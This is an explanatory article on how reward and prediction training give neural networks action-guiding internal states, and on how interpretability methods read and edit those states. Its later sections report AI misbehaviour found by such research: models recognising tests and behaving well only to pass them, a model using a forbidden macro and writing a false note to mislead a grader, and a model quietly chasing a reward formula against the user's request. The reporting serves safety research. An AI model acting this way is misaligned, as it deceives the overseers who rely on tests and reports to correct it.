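# How AI systems trained by reward and by prediction come to hold internal states that guide their actions

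## How training by reward and by prediction shapes a network

Chatbots, game-playing programs and many robots run on artificial neural networks. A network turns an input (a sentence, a camera image, a board position) into an output (a word, a steering command, a move) through a long series of additions and multiplications, which produces many intermediate numbers along the way. Some of these numbers carry information about the system's present situation or about what it will do several steps later, and when a researcher changes them, the system acts differently. Such action-guiding states occur in small agents that play games and in large language models, the networks that write the text in products such as ChatGPT. People disagree about how well the everyday words "plan" and "goal" fit these states. The states arise during training rather than being programmed by hand. Today, training mostly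 means training by prediction, training by reward, or one after the other.

### Weights and activations

The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once the system is in use. The activations are the numbers that the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change when a user types a different sentence. In the simplest case, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A deep network repeats this over many layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer below. The weights therefore hold what the network has learned during training, while the activations make up its momentary internal state.

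Training runs the network on an example, measures how good the output was, and calculates how a slight change to each weight would have altered that measure. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the measure. The calculation works backwards from the output through the layers, so a weight deep inside the network changes only to the extent that the activations it helps produce affect the output. The procedure doesn't specify what any internal activation should represent. If a pattern of activations comes to track the position of a wall or the subject of a sentence, it is usually because this improved the outputs.

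### Two signals and one update

In self-supervised training, the target comes from the data, so nobody has to label anything. The network reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An update then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. A network can be trained the same way to predict the next frame of a video. For language models, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as the sum, over all positions in a text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it.

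In reinforcement learning, the system chooses actions using its policy, a rule in its weights that gives each available action a probability based on what the system has observed. The system draws one action at random according to these probabilities, and the environment changes. Sooner or later, a program or a person assigns a number, called the reward. The update then makes actions that came before a high reward more likely and actions that came before a low reward less likely.

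A single update in training by reward can be identical to one in training by prediction, though the two sound like very different ways to learn. Take a network that chooses between two options, A and B. Its last layer gives them scores *a* and *b*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, so the probability of A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Both scores start at 0, so each option has probability 0.5. The network draws A and the reward is 1. The basic reinforcement rule adds to each score the step size, times the reward, times the rate at which the logarithm of A's probability rises with that score. For A's score this rate is 1 minus A's probability, which is 0.5; for B's score it is minus B's probability, which is −0.5. With a step size of 0.5, A's score rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's falls by 0.25. The probability of A is now e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25), or about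 0.62.

Now suppose A and B are two candidate next words and the training text continues with A. Prediction training also raises the logarithm of A's probability, with the same step size and rates, so A's score again rises by 0.25 and B's falls by 0.25.

| Feedback on option A | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the correct next word | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
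| A drawn, reward 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| A drawn, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A drawn, reward −1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.38 |
| A drawn, reward 1, baseline 0.5 | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0.56 |

As in the last row, most algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is roughly the reward to be expected anyway, so an action becomes more probable only when its outcome is better than usual. The difference between reward and baseline is called the advantage. In a real network, the weights produce the scores, so the update changes the weights. Because the same weights are used for every input, the update also changes what the network does on inputs that never appeared in training.

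The correspondence also holds beyond the toy case. Benhamou (2019), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning*, proved that policy gradient methods amount to learning from labelled examples with rewards in place of the labels. Language model researchers have also used the equivalence in the opposite direction. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats imitation of a fixed set of good answers as reinforcement learning in which the advantage is always 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same interpretation but points out that, without a baseline, the weighting doesn't reflect how well the model already handles a question. Its method corrects this by subtracting the model's current probability of success.

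Training by prediction uses a text that supplies the right next word, however unlikely the network thought it, while training by reward only grades what the system tried. Suppose the right option has probability 0.01. A prediction update raises its score by 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.5, every time. A reward update does so only when the system draws that option, about once in a hundred attempts, and in the other ninety-nine a reward of 0 changes nothing. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) conclude that, for language models, no version of the algorithm makes progress if neither the model nor its engineers can produce correct answers. An agent's actions can also change what it learns from later. A wrong turn in a maze changes everything the agent observes afterwards, whereas a wrong guess about the next word leaves the training text as it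 was.

Davis and Recht also work out what popular algorithms maximise when answers are either right or wrong. The oldest, REINFORCE, maximises the probability of a correct answer, averaged over questions. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers, comes close to maximising the logarithm of that probability. GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question and divides by the spread of their rewards, comes close to maximising the arcsine of the square root of that probability. All three objectives increase with the probability of a correct answer, so a sufficiently flexible model reaches the optimum of each by putting all its probability on correct answers. The objectives depend only on outputs, so two networks that give the same answers with the same probabilities score the same, even if they work differently inside.

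### Where the reward goes

In standard reward training, the reward is used to calculate updates to the model's weights and is not an input the model acts on. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* explains that the model acts over a number of episodes, a separate function scores its actions, and gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to make the high-scoring actions more likely. The essay compares this to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without ever giving any of them a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since gradient descent gradually edits one network rather than choosing among many finished ones, but it correctly shows that reward can shape behaviour without the agent receiving it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the same process in terms of circuits in the network. If a circuit makes grabbing rubbish more likely when rubbish is near, and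 grabbing rubbish earns high reward, training increases that circuit's influence.

A network can thus finish training with behaviour that earned a lot of reward but no activation that represents reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, written under the name TurnTrout, builds on this to make a wider claim about what trained agents pursue. TurnTrout limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, the kind in the worked example.

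A network can also represent reward. Designers can feed the reward back in as an input, and many agents have a value function, a component trained to estimate future reward. A language model can also learn about its training from what people write about how such models are trained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a measure for cases in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Researchers have to examine a given network to find out whether it represents its reward.

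A model-based agent is designed with a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and it uses this component to compare courses of action before it takes one. A chess program that plays out continuations on an internal board is an example. A model-free agent is designed without such a component. Its network takes in an observation and outputs probabilities of actions, and training adjusts the computation in between. "Model-free" describes only the design, so training could still produce something that works like a model of the environment, or like a search through possible moves, in the ordinary layers of the network.

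### Carrying information forward

Many tasks cannot be done well from the current observation alone. Suppose a lamp at the entrance to a corridor shows red or green equally often. The corridor forks at the far end, where the lamp is out of sight, and the reward is on the left if the lamp was red and on the right if it was green. A policy that uses only the current image will find the reward half the time at best, while a network that still holds some trace of the colour can find it every time. Updates that strengthen the trace therefore raise the reward. Training by prediction also favours keeping information from earlier inputs. After "The keys to the old cabinet", the choice between "is" and "are" depends on "keys", five words back.

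A delayed reward makes it harder to identify which actions led to it. Suppose the agent must pick up a key early on to open a door at the end, and the reward comes only after the door. The simplest algorithm multiplies the update for every action in the episode by that reward, even the updates for pointless detours. Over many episodes the updates for detours average out, because detours occur in failures as well as successes, while picking up the key is reinforced because every success requires it. Training on such tasks favours networks whose activations early in an episode carry information needed later, but does not guarantee them. If the reward in the corridor always lay on the left during training, a network that ignored the lamp would do just as well.

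How a network can carry information forward depends on its architecture. A recurrent network passes a state, which is a fixed-length list of activations, from one step to the next. At each step, it computes a new state from the old state and the new observation, then uses the new state to compute an action. Anything the agent retains about the lamp must be preserved in this list through every update along the corridor.

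Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, process each token through a stack of layers and store some of the activations computed at each layer. When the network processes a later token, a mechanism called attention looks up the stored activations of earlier tokens and mixes in the relevant ones. The store grows with the text, and later tokens do not overwrite earlier entries. In training, the error at a later token travels back through these look-ups and adjusts the weights that produced the earlier activations. So although the target at each position is only the next token, training also shapes the activations there to be useful at later positions.

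A transformer that generates text can also carry information forward through the text itself, because each token it produces is added to the input and processed from the first layer. In a standard transformer, the stored activations depend only on the weights and the text so far, so if an engineer deleted them, the network could rebuild them by processing the text again.

### How language models are made

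Developers train a language model first by prediction and then by reward. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues a user's text rather than answering it, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions with good responses and train it to predict those responses token by token. Preference tuning then uses pairs of the model's own answers and people's judgements of which is better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a mathematical problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests.

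For the reward stages the vocabulary of agents carries over directly. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) sets it out: the model is the policy, the question and the tokens written so far are the state, the next token is the action, and a complete response is an episode. ("State" in this sense is the situation the policy faces, not the activations inside the network.)

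Many developers now train models on extra mathematics, science and code before the reward stages, in a stage called mid-training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), mid-training instils habits that reward can then amplify, such as checking a result, going back after a mistake and splitting a problem into parts. The guide cites an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen models but failed on Meta's Llama. It attributes the difference to self-correction that Qwen already showed before this training. The arithmetic of the worked update gives reason to expect this result, since reward cannot strengthen a behaviour that the model never tries.

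The most visible product of the reward stages is the chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer or action. OpenAI states that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond, and that they learn in training to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why the extra text helps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, probably around a hundred in the largest models, and a hard question may need more successive steps than that. When the model writes down an intermediate result and processes it as new input, it gets another pass through all its layers. The chain of thought is therefore a working memory that people can read, but it does not record the full computation, because each token comes from a full pass of activations that the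 text does not show.

The balance between computation in written text and computation in activations is shifting a little. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, uses recurrent depth, which means that a token can pass through some of the same layers several times before the model writes the next one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had worked to preserve the monitoring of chains of thought since its first reasoning models. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation, just as adding ordinary layers does, and that a model with more hidden computation may need fewer written steps. Recurrent depth does not turn a transformer into the older kind of recurrent network. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that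 no hidden state accumulates over the whole text, and that extra loops on the same token presumably stop helping at some point. This limit applies to each token separately, and it would constrain the whole text less if the early loops at one token could look up activations that the late loops had stored at previous tokens.

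## When an internal state guides action, and how researchers test for it

An agent that reliably finds the reward at the end of the corridor must carry some trace of the lamp's colour to the fork. It is much easier to find a trace of something in a network than to show that the trace does a job like this one. To call a pattern of activations an action-guiding state is to make four claims about it:

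- someone can read information from it;
- the network uses that information;
- the information concerns something beyond the immediate output;
- the state lasts over several steps, or the network rebuilds it at each step.

A state can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Consider a language model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an example from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). When it has just printed 4, a researcher could probably read from its activations that 10 will come three numbers later. That information is readable, concerns the future and is available at every step, but the model doesn't need it, because it can just add 2 to the last number. An activation that makes "an" more likely as the next word fails different conditions. The model uses it, but it concerns only the next word and has no role after that word is printed. If the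 reward in the corridor had always been on the left during training, an agent might still carry the lamp's colour to the fork, but turn left whatever the colour was.

A state can meet all four conditions without being a plan. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But predicting the "is" in between doesn't require knowing the capital. Hanna and Ameisen use "planning" only for states that also shape the words leading up to the target.

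An edit to an internal state can change the next output and then fade, so researchers need to test separately whether the state lasts. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a recurrent network to predict how two objects move and collide. They edited its state of 192 activations once, to change one object's velocity, and gave it no further observations. Over the next twelve steps, the network's predictions followed the simulator's path for the new velocity closely enough to pass criteria set in advance. An edit along only four directions was enough. Edits meant to change an object's position failed their controls. The experiment shows that the network has a lasting state and uses it to predict, but not that the state guides behaviour, because this network never chooses an action.

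### Reading a state with a probe

Researchers usually read a state with a linear probe. They run the network on many inputs with known labels (red lamp or green lamp, say), record the activations *h* for each input, and train the probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from *h* while keeping the network's own weights fixed. The probe has a list of weights *w_k* for each class *k*, and the score for that class is the dot product *w_k* · *h*, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The formula that turned scores into action probabilities in the worked update then turns these scores into probabilities of red and green.

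Suppose two units encode the lamp's colour while the agent moves along the corridor. Their activations average (2, 1) after a red lamp and (−2, −1) after a green one. The later layers use only the first unit, sending the agent left if it is above zero and right if it is below. The first unit is noisier, so training gives the probe a larger weight on the second: *w_red* = (0.5, 1) and *w_green* = (−0.5, −1). For activations of (2, 1), the score for red is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 and the score for green is −2. The probability of red is e^2 / (e^2 + e^−2), or about 0.98.

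The probe is very accurate, yet its larger weight is on a unit that has no effect on the agent. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that any later layer does. Hanna and Ameisen note that probes are known to decode information that a model doesn't use.

A probe can also do the computation itself. If a probe with several layers is trained on activations that only record a chess position, it might learn to work out good moves from that position, and its accuracy would then reflect its own training. This is a reason to keep probes linear, though a linear probe with thousands of weights can still memorise a lot. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on the raw input. If it does as well there, the network's processing has added nothing that the probe needed. They can also use a control task, in which they assign labels arbitrarily so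 that nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent them. A probe that learns these labels too is memorising. In a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, researchers could also compare probes with the network's own channels.

### Changing a state

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and observe the effect. The simplest change is ablation, which removes part of the state, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. In the corridor example, setting the first unit to zero leaves the agent with no preference at the fork, but setting the second to zero makes no difference. Other methods remove all the information about a concept that a linear probe could read.

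Ablation can make a state look less or more important than it is. Later layers sometimes compensate for the missing part, which researchers call self-repair, so an important state looks unimportant. Setting a unit to zero can also cause damage that has little to do with the information removed, because the unit may hardly ever take that value. Comparing the results with random ablations helps. Hanna and Ameisen found that ablating random features in a language model occasionally hurt its performance, but multiplying random features never improved it. Multiplying their chosen features by five did improve it, which is harder to attribute to general damage.

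Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with the corresponding ones from another. If a researcher copies the first unit's activation from a green run into a red run, the activations become (−2, 1) and the agent turns right. Copying the second unit's activation leaves it turning left. Patching thus locates the part of the state that makes the agent act differently on the two inputs. Each value comes from a real run, but the combination may not. In this agent, −2 and 1 would rarely occur together. A patch that fails to change the action is hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in other layers or positions that the patch leaves intact. Patches to a single layer failed in a grid-world agent.

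Steering adds a vector to the activations while the network runs. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the standard way to compute this vector, which is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of contexts and subtract one average from the other. A researcher can also steer along a probe's weights. In the example, the probe's direction from red to green is *w_green* − *w_red* = (−1, −2), while the difference between the two averages is (−4, −2).

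| Vector added after a red lamp | New activations | Probe's probability of red | Agent's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 0.98 | Left |
| Probe direction, once | (1, −1) | 0.27 | Left |
| Probe direction, three times | (−1, −5) | below 0.01 | Right |
| Difference of averages | (−2, −1) | 0.02 | Right |

Adding the probe's direction once reverses the probe's reading, but the agent still turns the same way. Adding it three times turns the agent right but takes the network to (−1, −5), far from any state it reaches by itself. Adding the difference of averages takes the network exactly to the typical green state. In a real network with thousands of units, researchers can't easily see which of these has happened. A large enough vector will change almost any network's behaviour, and later layers may respond to a state that never occurred in training in ways unrelated to the hypothesis.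 Careful researchers therefore use small vectors, compare them with random vectors of the same size, and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same. Liu and Chen also compared their edit with edits aimed at the wrong target.

Steering has still had practical uses. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a Google DeepMind team, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. This is evidence that the model used whatever the vector represents. The DeepMind team says the main difficulty with such results is verifying that the change comes from evaluation awareness and not from a side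 effect of the intervention.

### Sparse dictionaries and circuits

To use probes and steering vectors, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to discover what a network represents without making that choice first. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so each unit takes part in representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations from a large dictionary of directions, and it is penalised for using many of them at once. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a person, a topic or a grammatical pattern. A person or a language model names each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards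 only the rebuilding, so unreadable features would do just as well if they rebuilt the activations equally accurately. A name can also describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to.

A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of computation by imitating one of the transformer blocks that process each token separately. It converts the block's input *h* into a list of features *z* = *f*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc), nearly all of them zero, and predicts the block's output as *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec. The matrices *W* and offsets *b* are learned, and *f* is a simple function. With a transcoder for every layer, researchers can calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the scores of possible next words. They represent these effects as arrows in a graph called a feature circuit. The calculation is exact only if they treat as fixed which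 tokens attention draws on and how the network rescales its activations.

A circuit is a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the circuit, a feature for Texas became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld take this experiment as their standard of a good test. The features belong to the transcoder, which only imitates the model, but the answer came from the original model, so a wrong hypothesis had a real chance of failing.

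Edits of this kind can fail. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers copied five dictionary features from a donor prompt into another prompt to change which form of a verb the model preferred. They counted a success only if a copy from a control prompt left the preference unchanged. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the control copies never changed the preference, but the average success rate was 0% with features from a standard dictionary and about 9% with the best of the alternatives. Five features may be too few to carry the information, so the result is stronger evidence against this edit than against the idea that the model represents grammatical number.

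By 2025, researchers who had worked extensively on sparse dictionaries had doubts about them. The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress mostly by how well a dictionary rebuilt activations with few features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concedes that it didn't know how to interpret this measure, since nobody could say how much error was acceptable. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Dictionaries also gave poor results when researchers tried to make models unlearn things, and with Sonnet 4.5 they did no better than the simple steering vector. But they were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person.

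The team decided to give dictionaries lower priority and to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now picks a task with a measurable outcome, tries prompting, probing, steering and reading the chain of thought first, and develops something more complicated only if these fail. Some readers disagreed, including a commenter on the post who argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that asking for results within ten years drives people away from such work. The team's advice seems right for the narrower purpose of testing whether a particular state guides action, because researchers can derive predictions from a hypothesis about one state without a full account of the network.

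### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a different way to look for unexpected internal states. The method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations where a word would normally go and writes a short description in English. The other, the reconstructor, learns by ordinary regression to reproduce the original activations from that description alone. The verbaliser learns by reward, which is higher the closer the reconstructed activations are to the originals.

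The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of text, which already gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies do not seem to have developed a private code.

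To test whether the model used what its activations represented, the researchers edited a text description of them. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of its activations at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt activations from both versions. Adding the difference to the model's activations made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence than a similar edit to a planned rhyme, which worked about half the time, because the edit didn't just push the model towards a word in the edited text. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's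 public service. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but say it could as easily be a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs, as a belief about reward.

Anthropic has used the method to audit models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the method's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. In training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. According to the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned this. In a more formal test, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers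 had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with this method and less than 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

The best-known finding is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as aware if the description of any one of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own programming work also counted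 as aware, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

No one can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same way. This is a good objection, and the checks can't rule out that explanation. They show that Opus 4.6 distinguishes tests from ordinary use in ways it does not write down, but not that it represents them as tests. The measure also doesn't show whether that state changed how the model behaved on these evaluations.

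The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model suspects anything. In a simulated test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 tokens mostly fell outside the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions.

They also report that the descriptions often invent details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test, reports that for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them by other methods. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims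 about the model's reasoning this way. The verbaliser might also infer things that the activations do not contain. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to apply the method to every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

The outside test also shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee plausible descriptions. Its researchers trained two autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one in the normal way and one starting from deliberately false summaries. The normal one scored 0.70 and the other 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even the normal one's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reward training. Inaccurate descriptions may score well because a few true details are enough to rebuild the activations fairly well. Even the deliberately false summaries almost always quoted the end of the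 text correctly, and the part of a description about the last token matters most for the reconstruction.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap using a reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the true description above versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing in a sample of 35. The descriptions therefore identify an activation very well, but a particular statement in one of them deserves little trust by itself.

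Later work has improved the method and made its limits clearer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B guess facts such as an essay writer's native language. It usually guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, which suggests the descriptions can bring out information the model holds but can't report. A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims made the descriptions considerably more accurate. Longer training on reconstruction alone made them less useful for some purposes, even as the reconstruction score kept rising.

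Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a related result for several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders. Researchers asked a predictor which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and it did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the concept that an edit targeted and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text described the concept as the cause only 0.6% of the time.

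## Representations of the current situation

A belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each situation that a system might be in, given everything it has observed. A world model takes a situation and an action and gives the probabilities of what comes next. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates this from the agent's choice of actions for some objective. Many researchers also use "world model" more loosely, for any internal representation of the current situation, such as the position of the pieces on a board. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for a model that predicts. In either sense, the model can leave out most of reality. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires only that it capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

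Belief states and world models are distinct from plans and goals. A plan would represent the agent's turn before the agent made it, and a goal would specify the outcome the turn is meant to bring about. The agent in the corridor could represent that the lamp was probably red, and that a left turn leads to the left-hand room, without tending to turn left. If its designers moved the rewards to the opposite sides and retrained it, the same belief would lead to a right turn.

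### Updating a belief

Suppose fog fills the corridor and the agent gets several glimpses of the lamp, each showing the right colour 80% of the time. Red and green are equally likely at the start. To update its belief, the agent multiplies the probability of each colour by the probability of the new glimpse given that colour, then divides each product by the sum of the two. After one red glimpse, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for red and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for green, so the probability of red is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. After a second red glimpse, the products are 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64 for red and 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 for green, so the probability of red rises to 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94. If the second glimpse is green, both products are 0.16 and the probability of red falls back to 0.50.

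| Glimpses so far | Probability that the lamp is red | Probability that the next glimpse is red | Chance of reward if the agent turns to the likelier side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Red, red | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Red, green | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A network that learns to predict the next glimpse scores best if it outputs the numbers in the third column, which depend on the past only through the belief. Training by reward also favours tracking the belief. After three glimpses, an agent that follows the majority finds the reward about 90% of the time, while one that follows only the latest glimpse finds it 80% of the time. But reward training requires less precision here, because the agent only needs to know which colour is more likely, whereas a predictor needs the probability itself.

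### The board inside an Othello model

The best-known early evidence that prediction produces such representations comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on discs that may have flipped many times. Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that this network, OthelloGPT, had 8 layers and about 25 million weights, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input never included the board, and the random games contained no good play to imitate.

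Li and colleagues could read the board from the network's activations with high accuracy, but only with a non-linear probe, which might have computed part of the board state itself. They therefore edited the activations to represent a different board, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says this confirms that the representation plays a causal role. Li and colleagues were more cautious and claimed control over the network's behaviour only "in certain situations".

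Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why earlier linear probes had failed. Those probes classified squares as black, white or empty, but the network represents each square as the current player's, the opponent's, or empty. Since the turn alternates, a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so no fixed direction in the activations stands for black. A linear probe trained with the new labels could read the board, and a simple linear edit to a square's representation made the network predict moves that were legal only on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

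By 2025, researchers broadly agreed that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to compute the legal moves, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises. Prediction errors at later moves also seem to affect how the representation develops. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which errors at later moves cannot adjust the activations computed at earlier ones. The myopic network represented the board much less well, but it also trained less stably and predicted less accurately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect on the board representation.

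### Beliefs about hidden processes

The list of moves in Othello determines the board exactly, so the belief state puts all its probability on one position. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, studied a case in which the network has to remain uncertain. They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, which are small machines that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. The network sees only the tokens. If η is the current list of probabilities over hidden states and *x* is the token just seen, the best possible update is

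η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability that the machine moves from the first to the second and emits *x*. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new probabilities sum to 1. For the lamp, which never changes colour, the table for a red glimpse has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

When a machine has three hidden states, any belief about its current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one of the machines, the beliefs that an ideal observer passes through form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on that machine's output, then used linear regression to predict the observer's beliefs from the 64 activations at the end of the last layer. The predicted beliefs formed the same fractal, which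 became sharper over the course of training. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't just a product of the regression.

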